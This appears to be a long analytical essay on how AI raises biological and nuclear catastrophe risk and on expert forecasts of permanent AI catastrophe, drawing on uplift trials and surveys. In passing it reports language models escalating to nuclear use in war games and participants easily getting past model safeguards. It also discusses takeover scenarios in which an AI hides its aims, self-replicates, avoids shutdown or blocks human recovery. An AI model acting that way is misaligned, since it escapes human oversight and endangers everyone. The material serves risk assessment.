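People often treat the dangers as separate in this way. Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* quotes a statement signed by hundreds of AI researchers that ranks extinction from AI "alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Its author, a scientist at RAND, finds pandemics and nuclear war more tangible concerns than AI doom. Someone could agree and still think AI is the main reason a deadly pandemic has become more likely.

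The narrower definition could therefore miss the largest risks. In the invented example, an AI office that counts only the risk from AI alone would report 2 points, and a biology office that counts only the risk from biotechnology alone would report 1. Half of the total risk would appear in neither report. Both offices would also conclude that the controls in the table remove no risk, although they remove more than either of the other measures.

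Ord is sceptical of "double catastrophes", which require two unlikely disasters to happen together. If two independent events each have a one-in-a-hundred chance, both will happen only once in 10,000 times. This is a good objection to a scenario in which an AI disaster and a natural pandemic happen to strike in the same year. It is much weaker when AI helps to create the virus, because one event then makes the other more likely. Ord accepts that a strong enough correlation would change the answer, and is open to seeing such cases worked out.

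Reporting the interaction on its own line is better than using either definition. The lines would be 2 points for AI alone, 1 for biotechnology alone and 3 for the two together, which add up to 6 without an arbitrary split. Virologists and AI researchers would have to estimate the third line together, and a government would have to decide which agency is responsible for reducing that risk.

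## How much does AI add to nuclear and biological danger, and would the damage be permanent?

AI could make an engineered pandemic several times more likely without making it harder to recover from. Rebuilding would also take longer if hospitals, farms and power companies relied on AI systems that stopped working in the disaster, even though that reliance would not make a pandemic more likely. Most research on AI and weapons concerns the chance of a disaster, so evidence about whether the damage would be permanent has to come mainly from research on how people survive and recover from collapse.

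### Forecasts of an AI-enabled epidemic

The largest survey of expert opinion on AI and biological weapons is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025). The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people who had done unusually well in forecasting tournaments, to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then revised their estimates for thirteen hypothetical advances in large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots.

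| Assumption | Median expert's estimate for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, but with safeguards | 0.4% |

The experts could allow for whatever AI progress they expected when estimating the risk in the first row, so that row does not describe a world without AI. The safeguards in the last row are measures to stop users from getting around a model's restrictions, and a law requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to check their customers and orders. Together they remove about nine-tenths of the added risk. If an annual risk of 1.5 per cent lasted for ten years, the chance of at least one such epidemic would be about 14 per cent, compared with 3 per cent at the lower rate.

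Most respondents did not expect AI to match the top virologists on the test until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 model had already done so by April 2025. This does not necessarily raise the risk to 1.5 per cent, because the experts may have assumed that a model able to pass the test could also guide a beginner through the physical work. If models can pass without that ability, passing is weaker evidence of danger than the experts thought.

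The forecasts also give little indication of whether the damage would be permanent. The experts estimated the chance of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people, which is about one in 80,000 people worldwide and far fewer than COVID-19 killed. A single percentage for all such epidemics does not show how likely the worst are.

### Novices in the laboratory

In the summer of 2025, the non-profit Active Site tested whether language models help beginners with physical laboratory work. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to the internet and the leading language models, with safety filters switched off, and the other 76 to have only the internet. For eight weeks,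 the participants worked without instruction on tasks that represent steps in making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

Four people in the AI group (5.2 per cent) and five in the internet group (6.6 per cent) completed the three core tasks. The AI group did better at growing cells, with 69 per cent succeeding against 55 per cent, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. The AI group also tended to get further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the results in an analysis they added afterwards, and estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4. The plausible range is from 0.74, which would mean that AI reduced the chance of success, to 2.62.

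So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial was easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the researchers provided the laboratory and materials and divided the work into separate tasks. But it may have understated what AI can do, because participants had only four hours of training with language models, and 40 per cent of those in the AI group never uploaded an image for a model to examine. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

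The results are very different when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult biological problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison. The models often did even better alone, which suggests that the novices were not using them as effectively as they could. Nearly 90 per cent of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

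Written tests overstate how much AI helps a beginner in the laboratory. A beginner can copy a correct answer from a screen, but needs practice to handle living cells and some experience to notice the model's mistakes.

Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters before they learned Active Site's results, and 65 of them again afterwards (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). The median forecaster had expected 12 per cent of the internet group and 27 per cent of the AI group to finish. Virologists were furthest off, with 30 and 40 per cent. Among the 65 who answered both surveys, the median estimated chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. These estimates are not directly comparable with those in the 2025 survey, because here an outbreak could also qualify by causing a trillion dollars of damage.

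The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 5 per cent of the internet group. That result would roughly double their estimate of the outbreak risk, to 0.7 per cent. The estimate would rise by less than the fivefold difference in success rates, presumably because an attacker needs materials, secrecy and a motive as well as laboratory skill.

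Both experiments used models from 2025, so they are poor evidence about the models of December 2026. METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, notes that companies launched four leading models during the Active Site trial. It proposes running such trials about twice a year, which would show whether the gap between written tests and laboratory work is closing.

### Experts and the developers' own judgements

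A trained biologist starts much closer to success than a beginner, so a little help could matter more. METR recommends starting pilot trials with experts now, but expects them to be harder to run than trials with beginners, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. Until those trials produce results, most of the evidence comes from the companies that build the models.

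Anthropic uses two thresholds for how much a model could help with biological or chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use a known weapon capable of catastrophic damage. It reaches the higher one if it could replace the rare specialists a well-funded team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats Claude Mythos 5.1 as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one (*System Card*, September 2026).

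Anthropic is unsure about both judgements. Biologists who tried to plan attacks with the model gave it a median score of 2 out of 4, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. But it made errors of scale, guessed at important figures and rarely produced new ideas. Two of the chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it zero.

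In a defensive exercise, five biologists worked with AI specialists to plan how to protect crops from an imaginary engineered disease. Graders could not reliably tell the plans of plant-disease specialists from those of other biologists, and seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the AI model. This is some evidence that AI can already substitute for part of an expert's knowledge. It is weaker evidence about weapons, because the teams wrote plans but did not have to make them work.

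Anthropic had been less confident about an earlier model, Mythos 5. It judged that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers, though it fell short of the higher threshold. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision, MCNAIR noted that the decision depended on labour-intensive tests. Such tests usually have few participants, so one dissenting chemist can make a large difference to the result.

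Since July 2025, OpenAI has also treated its most capable models as able to help novices make known biological weapons. These classifications are compatible with the Active Site results, because the trial measured an average effect on beginners, whereas the companies are deciding when to take precautions for newer models. METR argues that the companies should develop safeguards before a trial shows an urgent need, because good safeguards take months to build.

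GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* argues that AI agents can operate specialised biological design tools that used to require programming skills. This makes the tools accessible to novices and lets experts generate and test far more designs. Agents could also help people remove the tools' safeguards or build new tools for harmful purposes.

How a company releases a model affects whether it can correct a mistake. When Anthropic released its latest models in November 2026, it kept control of access. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the public gets a version with strong biology safeguards, and approved organisations can apply for one with fewer. If the models prove more dangerous than expected in a later trial, the company can tighten the safeguards. Nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded, so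 releasing one for download could permanently raise the chance of an epidemic, though people might still recover from every epidemic that followed.

### AI in nuclear decisions

Researchers cannot test nuclear war with volunteers, so they rely more on argument, history and war games. Early-warning systems have given false alarms even without modern AI. In September 1983, a Soviet system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the report false, partly because a real attack would probably have involved many more.

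AI could reduce such errors by comparing signals from many sensors. But the danger also depends on how people respond:

yearly chance of war from a false alarm = false alarms per year × chance that leaders launch because of one

Suppose a warning system gives one serious false alarm every ten years, and leaders would launch in response to one in a thousand of them. The chance of war is then one in 10,000 a year. A better system might give a false alarm only once a century, but after decades without an error, leaders might trust it enough to launch in response to one false alarm in twenty. The chance of war would then be one in 2,000 a year, five times as high, even though false alarms were a tenth as frequent.

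AI could also leave people less time to decide. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London discusses James Johnson's argument that faster decisions and opaque machine reasoning could disrupt the careful signals rivals use to avoid war. Survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggest that automation may make nuclear threats more credible because it reduces human control. A government might therefore give up some control to deter an enemy, and then be unable to stop an attack that began by mistake.

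AI could also threaten second-strike forces, the weapons meant to survive an enemy's first attack. AI that analyses satellite images could make mobile missile launchers and submarines easier to find. Even so, an attacker would need almost perfect information. If a country has five missile submarines at sea and its enemy has a 90 per cent chance of destroying each one, the enemy has only a 59 per cent chance of destroying all five. A single surviving submarine could devastate dozens of cities, which is a strong reason not to attack. But a government that fears losing its submarines may allow more people to authorise a launch, or prepare to launch on warning, and both make an accidental war more likely.

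Payne tested how language models behave in a crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In 95 per cent of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. Full strategic attacks happened, but rarely. No model gave in, however badly it was losing. GPT-5.2 was restrained in open-ended games but escalated much further when it faced a deadline, which is worrying because real crises often have deadlines.

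The games are good evidence that these models will use nuclear weapons in a simulation and that changes to the setting can greatly alter their behaviour, but much weaker evidence about real decisions. The models may have treated the crisis as a game to win, since nobody would die, and their choices depended partly on which moves were available. In a government, a model would also be more likely to advise officials than to command weapons. Researchers could measure the effect of this advice by giving groups of experienced officials the same simulated crisis, with and without advice from a model, and comparing how often they escalate.

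The US and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen in November 2026. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", and China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But no written statement after the talks included this agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Two years earlier, President Biden and President Xi had affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

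Such a commitment would rule out a machine that launches missiles by itself, but a false alarm could still mislead the person in charge, who would still have only a few minutes to think. An agreement would address more of the danger if it also required leaders to confirm a warning without AI, or limited countries' attempts to track each other's submarines.

### Could these weapons kill everyone?

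RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examines whether AI could cause human extinction. The researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to find one. According to The Sociable, the three scenarios they examined were nuclear war, engineered pathogens and malicious geoengineering (changing the climate to do harm).

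Michael Vermeer, who led the study, explains in Scientific American why a nuclear war would probably leave survivors. There are too many people, spread too widely, and too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, even if an AI system set off every one. ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist* reports that the researchers considered pandemics a bigger extinction threat than nuclear war or climate change. But even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave about 800,000 alive.

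Killing those last survivors would be a different task, because a virus spreads through contact and has fewer chances to spread as people die and the rest scatter. It might never reach some islands and remote settlements. An attacker trying to kill everyone would probably have to release several pathogens or keep searching for survivors after the first outbreak ended.

RAND concludes that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction. It would need to have extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep running without people to maintain it. Governments can therefore watch for specific developments, such as AI systems gaining control of weapons or factories that can run without workers.

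The most doubtful requirement is that the AI have extinction as a goal, since a system that wanted land and energy could cause extinction as a side effect, as in MIRI's argument. A scenario can also be fairly likely without meeting the study's standard of "conclusively". The study is about extinction, so it does not rule out a catastrophe whose survivors never rebuild, or a permanent loss of human control to AI.

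### Surviving and rebuilding

The researcher Luisa Rodriguez asked in 2020 whether a collapse of civilisation would lead to extinction within about a generation. She considered disasters that killed 50, 90 and 99.99 per cent of people, the last two with heavy damage to infrastructure. The 90 per cent case also included an extreme change in climate, such as a nuclear winter, in which soot from burning cities blocks sunlight. She thought extinction unlikely in all three cases, partly because a small number of survivors could live on the food and supplies everyone else had left behind while they learned to farm.

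A nuclear winter would be especially dangerous because it could ruin harvests everywhere at once. *Global food insecurity and famine* (Xia et al., 2022) estimates that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could cause more than five billion deaths from hunger. Scientists disagree about how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere, so the real number could be much smaller. Even if more than five billion people died, billions would survive, so the war would be one of the worst events in history but would not come close to causing extinction.

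People could survive a catastrophe but fail to rebuild society, so Haydn Belfield's *Collapse, Recovery, and Existential Risk* (2023) considers both survival and recovery. A small population, lost knowledge and depleted resources could each make rebuilding harder.

The number of survivors mainly affects how long recovery takes. Growing from 800,000 people to 8 billion, a 10,000-fold increase, would take about 900 years at 1 per cent growth a year, and about 9,200 years at 0.1 per cent, which is closer to pre-industrial rates. At the slower rate, if the survivors had a one-in-1,000 chance of dying out in each century, their total chance of dying out before the population recovered would be about 9 per cent. If humanity otherwise had a million years ahead, the delay would take up another 1 per cent of that time. The loss would be terrible, but far below the 50 or 90 per cent that Greaves suggests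 as the threshold for an existential catastrophe.

This calculation assumes that the survivors rebuild if they do not die out. There is some historical evidence for this, because people in several parts of the world independently invented farming, cities and writing. The evidence is weaker for industry, which began in Britain and spread before any other region could have developed it independently. We cannot tell from one case whether industrialisation was nearly inevitable or mostly luck.

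Survivors would have many books and working machines to study, but written instructions may not be enough. In the Active Site trial, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and access to almost everything on the internet, yet fewer than one in fifteen of those without AI finished the core tasks in eight weeks. The same lack of practical skill that obstructs a terrorist could slow people trying to make medicines after a collapse. However, more than half of the group without AI did learn to grow cells, and survivors would have decades rather than weeks.

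The shortage of easily reached fuel and ore that Bostrom describes could last much longer. Survivors would find plenty of refined metal in cars and buildings, which might be easier to use than ore, but energy would be harder to obtain. They might have to start with wood, water power and whatever coal remained near the surface, and it is uncertain whether those could support a second industrial revolution. Every decade of mining the most accessible coal would make such a recovery a little harder.

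At this stage, a language model on a solar-powered computer could be an excellent manual and could answer questions that no surviving book covered. But if AI had taken over most technical work before the disaster, fewer survivors would have learned to do it themselves.

### When a global catastrophe would become existential

Most of the ways AI could add to biological or nuclear danger lead to a global catastrophe that people could eventually recover from, unless something else made the loss permanent.

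| Event | Likely result | What could make the loss permanent |
|---|---|---|
| People use AI to make and release a virus | Anything from a local outbreak to a global catastrophe | Several extremely lethal pathogens that also reach isolated groups |
| An AI warning system contributes to a nuclear war | Global catastrophe, possibly with billions dead | Survivors unable to restore industry, or another disaster before they recover |
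| A misaligned system uses a virus or nuclear weapons | Global catastrophe if people can still shut the system down | A system that maintains itself and stops survivors from regaining control |
| One government takes over after a war or pandemic | Possibly a temporary dictatorship | AI surveillance and AI-run police that make the government impossible to remove |

The outcomes in the last two rows are the most likely to become permanent, because a misaligned system or an entrenched government, unlike a virus or a nuclear winter, can resist people's attempts to recover. The initial attack could succeed without killing most people, as long as it left them too weak or disorganised to prevent the takeover.

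For the first two rows, the chance of permanent loss can be much smaller than the chance of the event. Suppose AI keeps the risk of a human-caused epidemic at 1.5 per cent a year. Suppose also that one such epidemic in a thousand kills almost everyone, and that survivors fail to recover from one in ten of those. The yearly risk of an existential catastrophe is then

0.015 × 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0000015

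or about 0.015 per cent over a century. The first number comes from the experts' forecast, but the other two are invented, and if either were ten times higher, the result would be ten times higher too. Laboratory trials can improve only the first. Better estimates of the others would require research on how lethal and contagious an engineered pathogen could be, and on what small groups of survivors could rebuild with the tools and fuel left to them.

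## How likely do experts and forecasters think a permanent AI catastrophe is?

Estimates of the chance that AI will cause a catastrophe range from about one in a thousand to one in two. People do disagree that much, but they have also answered different questions. Some surveys are about extinction and others about the death of a tenth of humanity, and many do not mention permanence.

### The latest surveys

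The newest large set of estimates comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute announced in November 2025 with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and AI policy. In May and June 2026, the panel estimated how likely an AI-related catastrophe is to kill more than a tenth of the world's population within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

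| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Such a catastrophe need not be permanent, as Europe's recovery from the Black Death shows. The question also does not cover a permanent loss of control in which few people die. Sudden extinction would count as a catastrophe, so the experts' estimates for extinction should be no higher than those in the table. Their estimates for permanent disempowerment could be higher or lower.

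If AI progress is rapid, the panel's median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. That could be a step towards permanent tyranny, but the forecast does not cover how long the new regimes would last.

Forecasters disagreed about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. Some thought AI would soon be so involved in everything that they found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without it, while others treated the main dangers from other sources as separate from AI.

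In the largest recent survey of AI researchers, a team at University College London asked more than 4,000 of them, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that about 3 per cent named existential risk, 11 per cent malicious use and 9 per cent misinformation. The team did not ask for probabilities, so the result does not show that the rest thought extinction very unlikely. A researcher who put its chance at 5 per cent could still worry more about fake videos, which already exist.

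### What AI researchers said in 2023

The best-known probabilities from AI researchers come from an October 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). The survey covered 2,778 people who had published at six leading conferences and journals, and each person answered one of three versions of a question about extinction.

| Key words of the question | People who answered | Median | Mean |
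|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" causing the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| The first version, with "within the next 100 years" added | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

All three versions of the question mention permanence but combine extinction and disempowerment in one figure. A researcher who thought extinction almost impossible and permanent disempowerment 5 per cent likely would give the same answer as one who thought the reverse. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, acknowledges this in its *FAQ* and says there is some evidence that literal extinction accounts for only a small part of the total.

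The second median is also inconsistent with the first. It was twice as high, as in a similar 2022 survey, but a catastrophe caused by people's inability to control AI is one kind of catastrophe caused by AI advances, so it cannot be more likely. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so the mention of losing control most likely raised estimates by bringing a vivid danger to mind.

The means are much higher than the medians because a minority gave very high estimates. For the first version of the question, the median was 5 per cent and the mean was 16 per cent, so anyone citing either figure should say which average it is.

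### Specialists and superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute asked more directly about extinction in its 2022 tournament. According to an account by the institute and Rose Hadshar, 169 experts and superforecasters took part between June and October, with incentives to forecast accurately. They discussed their forecasts in several stages, so each group could learn from the other.

Grace and colleagues list the median estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

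- **Superforecasters:** 0.38 per cent
- **Nuclear and biological risk experts:** 2 per cent
- **AI experts:** 3 per cent
- **General existential-risk experts:** 4.75 per cent

The AI experts' estimate was about eight times the superforecasters'. The experts knew more about the technology, but people who already feared AI may have been more likely to specialise in its risks. The superforecasters had a record of accurate predictions, but only about the next few years and mostly about events with many precedents.

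The tournament's figures are not directly comparable with the 5 per cent in the researcher survey. The tournament question covered only extinction by 2100, which left out outcomes where people survive but lose control of their future. The first version of the survey question included those outcomes and had no deadline.

### The estimates of autumn 2026

In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the company and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher who stayed at Anthropic, then estimated a more than 10 per cent chance that AI will kill all humans within ten years, according to Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*.

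Hubinger's estimate is far above the expert panel's. Even assuming rapid progress, the median expert gave a 5 per cent chance that an AI-related catastrophe would kill a tenth of humanity by 2050. Hubinger gave at least twice that probability to a much worse event happening in less than half the time.

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at the UK's AI Security Institute, estimated "about a 50% chance we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI. He expects people's actions over the next two to ten years to decide the outcome, though the deaths could come later.

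Irving does not claim precision for his figure, which expresses his view that several basic debates about AI remain unresolved. But uncertainty about each debate does not by itself make the overall chance 50 per cent, because that chance also depends on how the debates' outcomes combine. Suppose three independent questions each have an even chance of turning out badly. The chance that humanity dies is one in eight if all three must turn out badly, and seven in eight if any one is enough.

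Paul Christiano, another prominent safety researcher, came closest to describing a permanent loss of control. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, quotes him as seeing a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". His warning covers disempowerment without extinction, but "meaningful" could mean a 1 per cent risk or a 30 per cent risk.

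In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate over such estimates and encouraged a myth of brilliant men building machines beyond ordinary understanding. Journalists, he says, then assume that the people who make the technology must know best, and rarely ask where their claims come from.

Ball is right that building language models does not make someone an expert on the survival of civilisation. This weakens the case for deferring to Hubinger more than it weakens the panel's forecasts, because the panel includes economists and policy specialists. Ball's point also does not show that the risk is small. A company might benefit from exaggerating the power of its products even if they were dangerous.

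Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, asks what could be "similarly bad" to extinction, and points out that many scenarios depend on facts outside AI research. If AI helped someone design a virus, the chance of extinction would depend on whether a virus that deadly is possible and how people would respond. Benthall adds that if it is possible, somebody might eventually invent it without AI, so governments should defend against engineered viruses in general. But delaying its invention could still matter a great deal if that gave governments time to build those defences.

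The journalist Carl Franzen gives more optimistic reasons for doubting extinction in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026). He argues that an AI system powerful enough to threaten humanity would also be intelligent enough to value humanity's existence, and that even if it were hostile, people could fight back with other powerful systems. The second argument is stronger because those other systems could stop an attack. The first depends on intelligence bringing concern for people, but a system could understand what people value and still pursue something else.

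### Forecasts that people can already check

Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, but some of the same groups also predicted how quickly AI would improve. Researchers in the 2023 survey gave AI an even chance of being able to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the first report on the expert panel, found that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040.

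In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, which some 10,000 AI agents had found in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). That was about 24 years earlier than the 2023 survey had suggested. The panel's forecast was better, since it had given the event a 60 per cent chance of happening by 2040. But if the experts had spread that 60 per cent evenly over the 15 years, they would have given the event only a 4 per cent chance of happening in the first year.

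The panel also underestimated progress in software. In spring 2026, its experts forecast how long a task AI would be able to complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, and AI had nearly reached it by May. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos model.

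A more worried group of forecasters did better at predicting AI progress. Three-quarters of the forecasters in Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gave at least a 10 per cent chance of "extremely bad" outcomes from human-level AI. The group's median forecasts for 2025 were mostly accurate on tests related to AI research.

These results are a reason to take rapid progress more seriously, and the expert panel thinks rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely by 2100. The results are much weaker evidence about what would follow rapid progress, because someone who predicts a test score correctly can still be wrong about whether governments would respond in time or whether survivors would recover.

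### Why the numbers are weak evidence

Forecasters often start with how frequently similar events have happened, but machines more capable than people have no precedent, so the estimate depends heavily on the comparison they choose. Comparing AI with earlier technologies, none of which has ended civilisation, suggests a low risk, while comparing it with a more intelligent species meeting a less intelligent one suggests a higher risk. Benthall quotes Hinton making the second comparison, in which he tells anyone who wonders what it is like not to be the most intelligent species to "go ask a chicken". Both comparisons are relevant, and no set of past cases shows how much weight to give each.

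Results can also depend on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of attendees at a Harvard University event, who answered a slightly altered version of a question put to AI researchers in 2023. Their median answer before the event was between 40 and 60 per cent, compared with 5 per cent among the researchers. People who choose to spend an evening on AI risk are probably more worried about it than most, although the altered wording and two years of AI progress may also have contributed to the difference.

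Only 15 per cent of the people contacted for the 2023 survey took part, so it could have the same bias towards unusually worried respondents. But the invitation did not mention risk, and respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median of 5 per cent. This bias is therefore unlikely to explain the result.

Wording is a more serious problem. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticises the survey for promoting the idea of an existential threat through its question. In a separate experiment, which AI Impacts describes, researchers asked one group to give the risk of extinction as "1 in X", after showing them examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who answered in the usual way.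 AI Impacts considers this result surprising and knows of no other study that has found it. But even a much smaller effect would matter when people disagree over whether a risk is 0.4 per cent or 5 per cent.

Forecasts of a permanent catastrophe are also hard to check, and a better questionnaire cannot fully solve this problem. Forecasters improve by finding out when they were wrong, but nobody can observe that a change is permanent, and if humans went extinct, no one would be alive to confirm that a forecast was correct.

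Even survival to 2100 would be only weak evidence about whose forecast was right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe by then and another gives 0.12 per cent, and we initially consider them equally credible. If no catastrophe occurs, the probability that the second was right rises only from 50 to about 56 per cent, because the first also thought survival was likely.

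Researchers have tried to avoid this problem by asking people to predict a later judgement instead of the event. For example, the expert panel has forecast whether most of its members will agree by 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Such a forecast can be scored, but it measures what panellists expect the panel to say, not the chance of the event itself. The Forecasting Research Institute reworded one result in *Introducing LEAP* for this reason. A future panel also could not observe whether a catastrophe was permanent.

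### What the disagreement can show

The estimates show that concern about permanent loss is common among people who know the technology. AI Impacts argues that this finding is useful because the public had often heard that nobody working in AI was worried. The 2023 survey is evidence against dismissing the risk as too far-fetched to study, though it cannot establish that the risk is 5 per cent.

The mathematician Timothy Gowers takes a similar view but gives no probability. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he says he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute partly because he does not know how worried to be. He wants as many people as possible to think seriously about the question because so much is at stake.

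For its 2024 study "Roots of Disagreement", the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI risk. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group, all specialists, gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent.

The study defined an existential catastrophe unusually precisely, as either human extinction or at least a million years with the world economy below a trillion dollars a year or the population below a million. This leaves out permanent disempowerment in a rich and populous world. Josh Rosenberg of the Forecasting Research Institute explained in an online comment that the team had wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but struggled to find a satisfactory way to judge whether a dystopia was unrecoverable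 or humanity's long-term potential had been lost.

The institute also asked how likely it was that more than 60 per cent of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The worried group's median was 32 per cent and the sceptics' was 1 per cent, a 32-fold difference, compared with about 170-fold for an existential catastrophe. Medians from so few people are only a rough guide, but the smaller ratio suggests that the two groups disagree partly about whether humanity would recover from such a loss.

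The participants then looked for questions that would be answered before 2030 and could change their minds. One of the best was whether independent evaluators would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. But they expected the answer to narrow the 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Neither group moved much closer to the other during the study, so most of the disagreement must rest on beliefs that a few years of evidence would not settle.

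The sceptics and the worried group were much closer about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried group 40 per cent, that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low wellbeing within the next thousand years. These harms need not be permanent, and they cover much more than the study's definition of an existential catastrophe. Even so, many of the sceptics seem more doubtful that a disaster will come this century than that AI could eventually do humanity severe harm.

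## Why might a permanent loss matter more than a larger temporary one?

Two people could agree on the probability of every AI catastrophe and still disagree about which to prevent first. One might choose the disaster that would kill the most people this century, and the other a less deadly one whose harm would be permanent. The case for preventing the permanent harm first has four premises.

1. **Future lives count.** Pain or happiness matters just as much in a thousand years as it does now.
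2. **The future may be long.** Civilisation could last for millions of years, so most of the people who will ever live may not have been born yet.
3. **Some events would change all of it.** Extinction and permanent tyranny are the obvious examples.
4. **People alive now can make those events more or less likely.**

Longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should largely determine what we do now, relies on all four. Many longtermists consider AI the leading source of existential risk this century. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) therefore argues that doubts about AI risk would also weaken longtermism and strengthen the case for working on poverty, global health and climate change.

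### Parfit's two wars

The best-known illustration comes from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), which compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit says most people see the greatest difference between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was much greater. With today's population of about 8 billion, the first war would kill 7.92 billion people and the second only 80 million more. But survivors of the first war could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will remain habitable for at least another billion years.

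Parfit expected two different groups to agree with him. Classical utilitarians would regret losing all the happiness that future people would have had. Others care little about total happiness but value science, art and progress towards a just world, and they would expect the greatest achievements to come in later centuries. The two groups could disagree, however, about a future in which AI systems took over all science and politics but kept people happy forever. A utilitarian might see little loss in that future, while someone who valued human achievement might see an enormous one.

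### A small lasting loss and a large brief one

Most choices are less extreme than Parfit's. Suppose a harm removes an amount *L* of value every year. It stops costing anything once people undo it, or once civilisation ends for some other reason and there is nothing left to lose. If *h* is the recovery rate and *r* is the background risk, the harm lasts 1/(*h* + *r*) years on average, so its expected cost is

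*L* / (*h* + *r*)

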